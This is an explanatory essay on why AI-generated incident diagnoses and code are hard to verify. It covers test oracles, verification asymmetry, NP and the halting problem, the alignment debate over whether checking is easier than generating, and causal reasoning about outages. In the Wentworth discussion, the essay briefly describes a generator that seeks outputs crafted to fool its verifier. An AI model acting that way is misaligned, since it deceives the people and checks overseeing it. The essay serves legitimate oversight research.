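# Why AI incident diagnoses and AI-written code are hard to verify

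## What does it mean to verify a diagnosis or a program?

Large language models write software and investigate failures in the systems that run it. Their code and diagnoses can look right and be wrong, so someone or something has to verify them, which means deciding whether to accept them. The model or person that produces the answer is the *generator*, and whatever decides whether to accept it is the *verifier*. The verifier can be an engineer, a set of automatic tests, a program that checks proofs, or a second language model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) uses the simplest version, in which one model writes a solution and another reads the problem and the solution, reasons about them, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect".

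The reliability of such a verdict depends on the evidence the verifier had, which differs a good deal between a diagnosis and a program.

### Incidents and root causes

An incident is a failure that interrupts or degrades a service people rely on. Companies that run large online services keep engineers on call day and night to deal with incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a collection of public incident reports from five cloud-based systems, divides an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. A monitor or a customer notices something odd, engineers judge how serious it is and pick a team, and the team looks for the cause and then applies a remedy.

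Engineers often mitigate an incident before they can explain it. *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes on-call engineers who steer traffic away from a failing device first and work out later why it failed, because providers try to stop the harm to customers within 30 minutes. The paper compares the job to medicine, where there are too many possible diseases to test for each one. Like a doctor, the engineer picks a likely hypothesis, runs a targeted test and then reconsiders.

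*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) defines root-cause analysis (RCA), the diagnostic part of this work, as identifying the originating fault behind a system failure. The word "originating" matters because the components of a large service depend on one another, so a fault in one causes problems in others. The *propagation path* is the chain of components from the fault to the visible symptom.

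To trace a failure, engineers use *telemetry*, the data that a running system records about itself. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts telemetry into three types. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as processor load or response time. Traces record the paths of requests through the components that handle them. Logs are the messages each component writes as it runs. The 335 failures in OpenRCA come with more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry.

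The symptoms of a failure can appear far from its cause. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an example at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. At 11:05, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that had always returned a clean list began returning duplicates. The query fed a configuration file for the company's bot detection. The file grew past a built-in limit of 200 entries, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it read the file. Users saw error pages that gave no sign a database was involved.

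The evidence was misleading as well as distant. The query ran every five minutes, and at first only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's own infrastructure, also went down at the same time by coincidence. The team suspected an attack, which was wrong but fitted what they could see. They weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, about two hours after the first errors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

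### What a model returns

The form of a language model's diagnosis depends on who built the system around it. In OpenRCA, the model receives a question such as which component failed in a given half hour, and why. It returns a short structured record, such as the component "tomcat01" and the reason "high disk I/O read usage". Some questions also require the time the failure began.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that can call tools and act on the results. Each agent starts from a user's complaint, inspects the system one query at a time, and then labels the faulty component and the type of fault. A tool that Meta described in 2024 narrows thousands of recent code changes to five suspects. CloudIR-Bench requires free-text reports.

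In a real incident, the AI's answer is more like a colleague's running commentary. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, describes a New Year's Eve when server errors began to climb. Claude queried the logs, found a crash in the code that handles images, and kept investigating. It found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images, and that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts that someone had created in the same period with the same email template. Claude concluded that this was fraud, while Palcuie would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug.

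When a model is asked for code, it returns a program or a change to an existing one. The verifier can run code, which isn't possible with a diagnosis, but a run shows only what the code does, and the verifier still has to determine whether that is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a small function, isLeapYear, that should return true for leap years. If it returns false for 1900, the verifier needs some way to tell whether that is the right answer. Software testers call whatever provides that judgement a *test oracle*. The right answers for leap years are common knowledge, but for most real programs nobody has them in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work.

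### Three things called verification

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues from before the era of language models, compares a real oracle, or verifier, D with an ideal *ground truth* G that always gives the right answer. D accepts or rejects a behaviour *a*. It is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound verifier accepts some wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers it accepts is its *false acceptance rate*.

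Barr and colleagues point out that nobody can know G except in trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) observes that engineers may disagree about what a program should do, so there may not even be a single G. When people who score models speak of ground truth, they mean only the answer they have agreed to treat as correct.

The most familiar activity called verification is scoring an output against a recorded answer. Xu and colleagues give a diagnosis one point if every element matches the recorded cause and zero otherwise. They list the possible components and reasons in the prompt so that differences in wording don't prevent a match. The code equivalent is to run isLeapYear on 1900 and compare the output with a stored "false", which takes no expertise.

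The work that needed expertise came earlier, when somebody established the correct answer. Wang and colleagues broke the system on purpose (fault injection), so they knew the cause. Meta used past investigations that its engineers had solved. For OpenRCA, three experienced engineers reviewed 412 failure records and kept 335, dropping those whose telemetry was missing, revealed no cause, or pointed to a different cause from the one on the label. People can disagree even when copying the cause out of a finished report. Two annotators did this independently for CloudIR-Bench, and their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about 0.9 for reports from Microsoft and Google but only about 0.63 for those from GitHub and Atlassian.

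A second activity is checking a program against a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check it against. Mughal and Bilal ask that the specification be explicit and open to inspection, such as a requirement, a structured rule, or the description at the head of a function. An instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" does not qualify, because it doesn't describe what the program is for. The specification of isLeapYear is the calendar rule (divisible by 4, except for centuries not divisible by 400), which covers every year, unlike a stored answer for 1900.

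Diagnoses rarely have a specification to be checked against. A payment service's specification can be used to show that the service is failing, but it does not describe what a true explanation of the failure would look like. The closest equivalent is the evidence graph that Wang and colleagues attach to each of their 754 cases. It lists the intermediate facts that an investigation must establish to justify its conclusion, and it allows different routes to them. Because agents sometimes name the right cause without supporting evidence, Wang and colleagues use the graph to check whether a diagnosis is *grounded*, meaning that evidence the agent collected connects the cause to the symptom. But they drew up each graph after the fault had been verified, so an engineer in the middle of an outage has no such graph.

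That engineer has to judge without a known answer or a specification, as does a reviewer reading a code change whose purpose nobody wrote down. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the final source of oracle information, who may know undocumented expectations and habits of the field. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, reports that engineers cannot tell at first sight whether a model's proposed root cause is correct, because wrong proposals usually look correct too.

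One response is to have a language model, called a *judge model*, evaluate another model's outputs. *ATLAS* (2025) describes this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", as using an advanced model as a cheap substitute for human assessment. Mughal and Bilal argue that this is not a separate kind of verification, because the label describes only how someone reached a verdict, not why anyone should trust it. A judge model that is given the calendar rule is checking against a specification. Without the rule, its verdict rests on whatever it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal's test is to ask what one would point to if someone challenged the verdict.

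Much of the field does poorly by that test. Just over half of the 83 studies of language-model oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Some of these compare the program with an earlier version or a separate implementation, but others rely on a model's judgement alone, which can be inconsistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which reserves judge models for criteria that can't be computed, found that one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

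Benchmarks mostly compare a model's answers with known ones, but engineers at work usually have to judge an answer without a known one to compare it with. A benchmark score estimates how often a model is right, but doesn't show engineers which of its answers are wrong. If a model is right four times in five, an engineer with a single diagnosis still has to work out whether it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by attaching a calibrated confidence to each diagnosis, so that about 70% of the diagnoses marked 70% are correct. This helps engineers decide how much effort to spend on checking a diagnosis, but they still have to check it.

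### The "need a more intelligent model" argument

If judging takes expertise, it is natural to wonder how much. One line of reasoning ends at the conclusion that checking a model would need a more intelligent model. The phrase describes a problem and is not an established term. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one takes the knowledge needed to produce the right one.
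2. So the verifier must be at least as capable as the generator.
3. If a more capable model were available, people would use it as the generator.
4. So the best model in use has no adequate verifier.

Palcuie gives an example that fits step 1 well. Claude's servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process the same text again. When the cache fails, the servers must redo that work, so the graphs show the volume of requests doubling just as the errors appear. When shown such a graph, Claude would conclude that demand had risen and that the team should add servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Palcuie thinks a new member of the team would immediately believe Claude. An experienced engineer can catch the mistake, but doing so takes the same knowledge as making the right diagnosis.

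The New Year's Eve fraud suggests the opposite. Palcuie would not have found it alone, but could recognise it once the accounts and the image counts were on the screen. Whether step 1 holds therefore depends first on the asymmetry between solving a problem and checking a solution, which is a theoretical question. It also depends on what evidence an incident leaves behind and how much a passing test suite establishes about a program.

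Step 2 can be tested directly by giving a weaker model or a less expert person the output of a stronger generator and counting the wrong answers they accept. It also has a loophole, because a second copy of the same model would count as "at least as capable". *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), an essay with a similar argument, calls it circular to pair a solving model with a verifying model when checking is about as hard as solving, because it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds. Its examples are translation and extracting figures from badly formatted documents. It puts coding among the tasks that are easier to check, since one can compile and run a program. *Beyond Leaderboards* cites evidence that judge models favour their own output, which is another reason to distrust a second copy, and recommends a judge from a different model family when comparing vendors.

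Step 3 has more to do with money and habit than with logic. A team might well write with a cheap model and keep an expensive one for checking. In one trial in *Beyond Leaderboards*, where models converted files, the 1,802 calls to judge models cost more than twice as much as the conversion.

Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps alone. It also assumes that no person can do the checking either, so the skills and working conditions of engineers are part of the evidence. Its other assumption is that the verifier must judge the answer as it stands. But a generator could be required to supply a *certificate*, extra material such as a proof or an input that makes a program fail, so that a much simpler checker can do the job. How far this is possible for code, and whether anything similar exists for a diagnosis, matters more to step 4 than the ranking of models does.

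## Is checking an answer always easier than finding one?

A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but a child who knows the rules can check the finished grid in a minute or two, without being any good at sudoku. So telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one doesn't always take the knowledge needed to produce the right one, which makes step 1 of the argument false as a general rule. That step may still hold for programs and diagnoses if they lack whatever makes sudoku easy to check.

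### Three groups of tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares the effort of solving a task with the effort of checking a solution. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. So are the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark for models that search the web. Finding an answer can mean visiting hundreds of sites, but a direct search will often confirm it. Other tasks take about the same effort either way. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again. Some tasks take longer to check than to solve. A diet of bison and broccoli is quick to propose, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good.

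Software falls into two of these groups. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check, because a team of engineers needs years to write the code but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But he puts some data-processing programs with the 900-digit sums, because reading someone else's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it.

The difficulty of checking depends on what the checker is trying to establish. The layperson uploads a photo, sees it appear, and judges the site by its behaviour. That test doesn't show whether a stranger can read private messages, or what happens when two people claim the same username at the same instant. A data-processing program is harder to judge by its output. If a program prints average sales for each month but mistakenly skips every refund, the table looks as plausible as a correct one, so the checker has to read and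 understand all of the code. The Instagram website would also be hard to check if someone asked for assurance that no stranger could ever read a private message.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming exercise. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models graded answers to hard competition problems. The models were scored on how well their grades agreed with those of a reliable rule-based grader, with 1 as perfect agreement. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.97 when it had the reference answer. A model with 671 billion parameters scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. However, somebody had to solve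 the problems to write the reference answers.

Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

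Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more of these properties a task has, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, models improve fastest at tasks that already have good checkers. But a test suite can run quickly and at enormous scale and still accept many wrong programs, in which case it fails the fourth property.

### What a certificate does

An answer key is useful only to a checker who trusts whoever wrote it. A certificate doesn't require that trust. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, a large class of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to NP if there is a fast checking program V that takes a particular case x and a proposed certificate c, and meets two conditions:

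- If the answer for x is yes, some short c makes V(x, c) accept.
- If the answer for x is no, V(x, c) rejects every c.

"Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, and "short" means the length of c is limited in the same way. For the question "does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid.

The condition on "no" answers is the one that matters for the "more intelligent model" argument, because it means V's false acceptance rate is zero regardless of who or what wrote the certificate. Even if V is a few lines of code and the generator is the most capable model available, the generator cannot make V accept a wrong "yes".

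P is the class of questions that a fast program can answer without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since V can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether NP also contains questions that no fast program can answer without a certificate. Most computer scientists expect that it does, but nobody has proved it either way. Even if P turned out to equal NP, checking a completed sudoku would be as easy as it is now.

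Multiplying two primes shows how much a certificate can help someone check an answer. It is easy to multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 can test whether it is the product of exactly two primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but won't find a factor until the 24th prime, 89. Someone who also has the two factors only needs to multiply them and check that both are prime.

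For numbers this small, being given the factors saves only a few minutes. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), checking the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible. Fast tests can also confirm that the factors are prime, so the whole check is quick. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a proof that no fast method exists would also settle P versus NP.

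Whoever made the large number already had its factors and could have passed them on with no extra work. The checker needs only arithmetic if given the factors, but otherwise has a harder job than the maker did.

### "Some input fails" and "no input fails"

The definition of NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer but not for "no" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there is no obvious short proof that a sudoku has none. It is also an open question whether "no" answers to questions in NP always have short certificates.

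Claims about programs divide in the same way. If isLeapYear returns true for 1900, 1900 is a certificate for the claim that the function fails on some input. Anyone who knows the calendar rule can run the function and see the failure. But no single input can show that the function never fails.

*The verification asymmetry* (Saghir, 2026) applies this distinction to computer security, where an attacker asks whether a bug exists and a defender asks whether all the bugs are gone. The defender's claim can sometimes be checked, although Saghir says nobody can check it. For example, a computer can run isLeapYear on every year from 1 to 9999 in well under a second. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10^22 years. If someone can find a proof, it can cover every input at once.

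Even one of Wei's model cases has a part that is hard to check. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and tests them, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement by measuring it, and can tell which of two is better. But confirming that an arrangement is the smallest possible requires ruling out all the others.

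Programs can also run forever, which sets a stricter limit. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops otherwise. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

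*Rice's theorem* extends this limit from halting to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Identifying leap years correctly is one such property. Given any program Q, one can write a function that runs Q, discards the result, and then applies the calendar rule. This function is correct for every year if Q stops, but never returns an answer if Q runs forever. A checker that could always tell whether a function identifies leap years correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

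These theorems apply to every checking program, so even a more intelligent model can't provide a checker that works on all programs. But any one program either halts or doesn't, and a person or a tool may well be able to find out which. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that people routinely predict some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code, and that programmers can write code to make this easier.

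A checker can also leave some cases undecided. The discussion of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes an analyser that can report that a program is secure, that it is insecure, or that the result is uncertain and the author should improve the program. Such an analyser doesn't contradict the halting problem, because it doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program.

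### The dispute over Wentworth's post

AI safety researchers care about these results because they want to know whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, set off a long argument about this with a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people who have thought about P versus NP draw too broad a lesson from it. NP consists, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so one can conclude only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy.

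Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no general procedure can verify that a given program halts. One commenter offers the product of two primes as a better example, because it is easy to make and hard to recognise.

Both examples depend on what "generate" means. Another commenter points out that in P versus NP, the generator has to solve a given problem. In Wentworth's example, the generator can choose any program that halts, while the verifier has to check whatever program it receives. This is a fair objection to treating the example as a reversal of P versus NP, but the example is still relevant to generated code, because a model can usually write a program in many ways and the reviewer has to check the one it wrote.

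Several commenters reply that a verifier who asked for a program that halts, and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can send it back and ask for something simpler. One suggested rule is to accept only programs without loops or recursive calls (functions that call themselves). In the terms of Barr and colleagues, that rule is sound but incomplete, because every program it accepts halts but it also rejects many good programs.

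This reply answers the halting-problem objection to delegation, at least where an easily checked program would do the job. A comment in the thread gives the example of websites that let users write in a simple markup language because it is hard to verify that arbitrary HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless. But some useful programs need loops, and a rule that rejects all loops would exclude those programs.

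The verifier also has to notice that something is unclear before sending work back. Someone in the thread replied that a generator may be looking for cases that fool the verifier, and these can seem perfectly clear. This is a weakness of relying on a reviewer's feeling that code is obviously fine, but not of a mechanical rule like the ban on loops.

The best-known reply concerns security flaws. The commenter concedes that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place and a defender has to search everywhere, but argues that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone correctly points it out. The commenter had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained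 them. If a reader can't follow the explanation, the person who found the flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He expects that people won't reliably find the subtle bugs in an entire code base written by a model. But if a second model points out possible bugs, judging whether each one is real is much easier than finding it.

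This reply defeats step 1 for a large and useful class of claims, because a reviewer can reject a program over a flaw they could never have found themselves. But another commenter asks what happens when the second model finds nothing more to report. Even after fixing every flaw it found, people still need a reason to believe that the code does what they want, and the reply doesn't make that easy to check.

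If the second model reports no flaws, that is still some evidence that the code is sound. Suppose that 30% of code changes of a certain kind contain a serious flaw, and that the model detects 90% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that a change is flawed falls from 30% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. That may be acceptable for a photo filter but far too high for a payment system. Reviewers also can't learn the 90% detection rate from the code under review. They have to measure it in trials on code with known flaws, and a model that tends to miss the same kinds of flaws as the generator may do worse on the generator's code than it did in the trials.

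The reply also applies only to correct claims, and a model can easily produce false ones. SRLabs, a security consultancy, describes automated systems that generate plausible security reports and leave the software's maintainers to do the work of checking them. To dismiss a report that an attacker can get in through some function, a maintainer may have to establish that no input to that function lets anyone in, which is again the difficult kind of claim. Requiring every report to include a working attack solves much of this problem, because the maintainer can run the attack.

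A more technical reply is that checking can never be harder than finding, as long as both concern the same yes-or-no question and any valid proof system is allowed. If an algorithm A finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, one can define a new system in which the "proof" is blank and the checker runs A. The checker then does the same work the finder did, so it needs no more effort.

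That is correct, and it refutes the idea that checking an answer to a fixed question can be harder than answering it from scratch. But it doesn't much help anyone who wants a weaker checker, because this checker has to be able to run A. In the worst case it redoes the whole job, which is what step 2 of the argument requires. Anyone hoping for a weaker checker has to rely on the other part of the comment, that there are probably many problems where some proof system makes checking an answer practical but no proof system makes finding one practical. Mathematicians haven't proved that either, but it refers to things like the hardness of factoring.

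The rejoinder about adversaries includes the remark that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. That commenter thinks a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating work to AI. This is reasonable when mistakes are recoverable and the generator will face many more checks, but not for a single change that could destroy a company's data.

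### Questions that nobody has written down

NP, the halting problem and Rice's theorem all assume an exact question. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) describes Wentworth's disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, while Wentworth thinks most goods in an ordinary house are worse than they could be, in ways their owners never notice. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws.

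A commenter replies that this confuses two claims. Christiano's side holds that checking something is often *easier* than making something equally complex, which doesn't mean that checking is *easy*. Step 1 of the "more intelligent model" argument fails if checking takes less knowledge than producing. But if a model writes code far beyond what its reviewers could write, checking it can take much less ability than writing it and still take more than the reviewers have. Only experiments can show how large the gap between solving and checking is for actual models.

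In an example from the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 post, someone building an app pays a contractor for one part and receives a large chunk of C code. The buyer wants to know that the code does what they want and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving such things, but writing a specification of what the buyer wants in the language of those tools can take as much work as writing the code, and the buyer may not know exactly what they want. University of Cambridge teaching material on AI-written software notes that a proof guarantees only that the code matches the specification, which may be wrong.

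A comment there also explains why reading someone else's code can be harder than writing one's own. Authors can keep to techniques they understand, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author used. A reviewer who gets lost can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. The danger is that a reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something.

Another example in the same discussion is about a lack of information. A company has 100 workers, each responsible for one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and it can't afford to test the whole product repeatedly. After the product launches and fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector widget still can't tell whether that part was to blame, because isolating the faulty parts would itself be a large and expensive project. If the company never recorded how each part behaved, a cleverer investigator may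 not be able to tell either. For the same reasons, an engineer may be unable to tell whether a proposed root cause of an outage is correct.

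## Why is a diagnosis hard to confirm, even after the incident is over?

An engineer who names the root cause of an outage is claiming that the service would have kept running without that fault. Nobody can observe this directly, because the fault did occur. Engineers have to infer it from the surviving evidence and from experiments on a system that has since changed.

### What it means to be the cause

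Philosophers call a statement about what would have happened otherwise a *counterfactual*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) summarises the best-known definition of causal dependence, which David Lewis gave in 1973 using counterfactuals. When two separate events, c and e, have both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c. For events that involve chance, Lewis later required only that e would have been much less likely without c. That version applies to a bug that crashes a server on one request in a thousand.

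By this definition, the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 had at least three causes. If engineers had not changed the database permissions, the configuration file would have stayed small. If the limit had been well above 200 entries, the larger file would have loaded. If the routing software had ignored a file it couldn't load and kept the previous one, traffic would have kept flowing. Three engineers could agree completely about what happened and still each call a different one of these the root cause.

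Choosing among causes is partly a matter of convention. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl define causes relative to a model of the situation, and whoever builds the model decides which events to consider and which to treat as background. A model of a forest fire will usually include lightning and a dropped match but not oxygen, although the fire needed oxygen too. Halpern and Pearl see this as an advantage, because people can then argue openly about which model represents the situation better.

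*Cause and Norm* (2009) argues that ideas about proper behaviour also affect which cause people name. In a standard example, a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if either had watered them, but many people count only the gardener's failure as a cause, because watering was the gardener's job. Engineers who blame the permissions change and not the 200-entry limit may be doing something similar. A company can settle which cause to name with a rule, such as always tracing a failure back to the last change somebody made. Without a rule, a verifier may reject a true diagnosis because it stops at a different point in the chain of causes than the verifier expected.

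A diagnosis is also hard to confirm when a second cause would have produced the same failure. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down just before fire B arrives, so A caused the loss, but the house would have burned down without A. Similarly, a bad configuration might crash a server at 3:00 when a memory leak would have crashed it at 3:10 anyway. By Lewis's simple test, the configuration didn't cause the crash, because the server would have gone down without it.

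Halpern and Pearl solve this by testing whether the effect depends on the cause under some other contingency, for example if fire B had never started. They allow only contingencies that don't interfere with the process that was really under way, since otherwise fire B would count as a cause too. To apply this test to the server, an engineer needs telemetry good enough to show which of the two faults was actually bringing it down at 3:00.

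A failure may also need several factors together, none of which would be enough alone, according to *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running. The system may also have to be in a particular state before it can fail. For these reasons, according to the chapter, engineers can often find only "probable causal factors" in production.

### What disappears with the incident

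Engineers usually restore a service before they look for the cause of the failure, and this changes the system they will later investigate. Google asks engineers to save logs and other evidence, but a restart still erases the program's memory, which may have held the only trace of the fault.

Even while a failure continues, the telemetry may not cover where it is happening. Google describes a customer's application that suddenly became almost ten times slower. The tracing tool showed a gap of about 250 milliseconds near the start of each request. The application was doing something during that gap, but the tool recorded only calls between programs, and the application made none in that time.

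One theory was that the database lacked an index, because one slow type of database call had increased at the same time as the delays. The engineers dropped this theory after noticing that images, which didn't come from the database, were also slow. The real cause emerged only after the customer's developers added measurements inside the application. An automated security scan had triggered an old bug that created thousands of access-control records in half an hour, and the application was checking all of them on every request. A more capable investigator might have suspected this sooner, but couldn't have confirmed it from the original telemetry.

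Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* gives examples where the recorded cause seems impossible to recover. Traversal sells a competing approach to diagnosis, so it has an interest in criticising the benchmark, but anyone with the dataset can check its examples. In one, the recorded cause is high memory usage on a database server from 14:57, but the server's memory was about 98% full both before and after that time. In another, 13 components behaved abnormally, and the one recorded as the cause had fewer anomalies than many of the others. Xu and colleagues had three experienced engineers remove failures whose telemetry revealed no cause, so if Traversal is right, the engineers missed some.

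### Why a successful fix is weak evidence

The most natural way to confirm a diagnosis is to apply the remedy it suggests and see whether the service recovers. A recovery is weaker evidence for the diagnosis if the same remedy would also have worked for other causes.

Suppose a service has stopped responding and an engineer has three possible explanations. Cause A is a memory leak, meaning the program keeps taking memory without releasing it. Cause B is stuck connections. Cause C is a faulty network device. Based on past incidents, the engineer gives A and B a 40% probability each, and C 20%. A restart clears the failure 90% of the time if the cause is A or B, and 10% of the time if it is C.

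The engineer suspects a memory leak, restarts the service, and it recovers. Multiplying the prior probability of each cause by the chance of recovery under that cause gives 0.36 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.02 for C. Dividing each by the total, 0.74, gives updated probabilities of about 49% for A, 49% for B and 3% for C. The service recovered as expected for a memory leak, but this shows only that C is improbable, and A is still no more likely than B.

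A failed restart would have been more informative. A restart usually works if A or B is true, so a failure would have raised the probability of C from 20% to about 69%.

To separate A from B, the engineer needs a test for which they predict different results. Suppose memory use has a 90% chance of climbing again after the restart if A is true, but only a 10% chance if B or C is true. If it does climb, the engineer multiplies again, which gives 0.324 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.002 for C. A's probability is now about 90%.

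| Cause | Before the restart | After the restart works | After memory also climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: memory leak | 40% | 49% | 90% |
| B: stuck connections | 40% | 49% | 10% |
| C: network device | 20% | 3% | 1% |

(The figures are rounded, so the columns don't all add up to 100%.) The second test takes almost no effort, since the engineer only has to watch a graph, and it is much more informative than the restart that ended the outage. But the test is slow, and a team whose service is running again may have moved on to other work. And if the true cause isn't on the engineer's list, the calculation will still divide all the probability among A, B and C.

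A remedy can work while the cause remains unknown, as happened with Google's slow application. The customer had a public launch the following week, so the engineers recommended moving the application to the machine type with the most processing power. Response times became acceptable and the team could go ahead with the launch. The improvement didn't reveal the cause, because extra processing power would have helped with almost any fault that made the application do too much work.

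Failures also go away on their own. Anyone who had restarted a server just before one of the brief recoveries in the Cloudflare outage would have had convincing evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this effect in language-model agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late deliveries. They collected 62 runs in which an agent consistently failed, and they could restore the simulation to its exact state before any step. When they picked a step at random, repeated the agent's own action and let it carry on, the agent completed the task 27.7% of the time, even though nothing had been corrected. The figure doesn't transfer to live services, which differ from office agents, but any trial of a remedy needs a comparison with doing nothing.

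Canale and Soulis build that comparison into their scores. They have a model read a failed run and propose one replacement action, then rerun the task five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates. Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, had a success rate of 55.8% with its replacements and a score of 51.3 points, so most of its successes were due to the repairs.

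Even a repair that passes this test may not identify the root cause. In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 would fix the run. They accept either repair, since an operator mainly wants one that works, but they acknowledge that a study of why agents fail would need more.

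### Experiments that can confirm a cause

To test a counterfactual directly, an engineer has to create two situations that differ only in the suspected cause. On a live system, the closest an engineer can get is a rollback, which means undoing a recent change. Google recommends examining recent changes early, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. If errors stop after a rollback, the change is much more likely to be the cause.

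However, a rollback usually restarts the program too, so it also clears faults that any restart would have cleared. A more convincing experiment is to apply the change again and see whether the failure returns, but few companies would deliberately cause a second outage for their customers. Trying the change on one isolated server limits the damage, but some failures appear only when many servers interact.

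Rolling back a program may corrupt its data if the new version has already saved data in a format the old version can't read. Rollback also doesn't help when nobody changed anything. In the slow application's case, the latest code and configuration changes had finished days before the trouble began.

Engineers can reproduce the failure in a separate test system, where they can try things that would put customers at risk in production. But a second copy of the system costs money, and it may lack the traffic, data or history that produced the failure. Some faults depend on two operations happening in an unlucky order within a fraction of a second, and Google says engineers may have to settle for less certain evidence about those.

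*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a reproduction that worked very well. Plumbline is a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models, and a coding agent runs its tests under human review. One training job on eight machines ran out of memory almost immediately. The logs showed that processors had each requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but not which operation was responsible.

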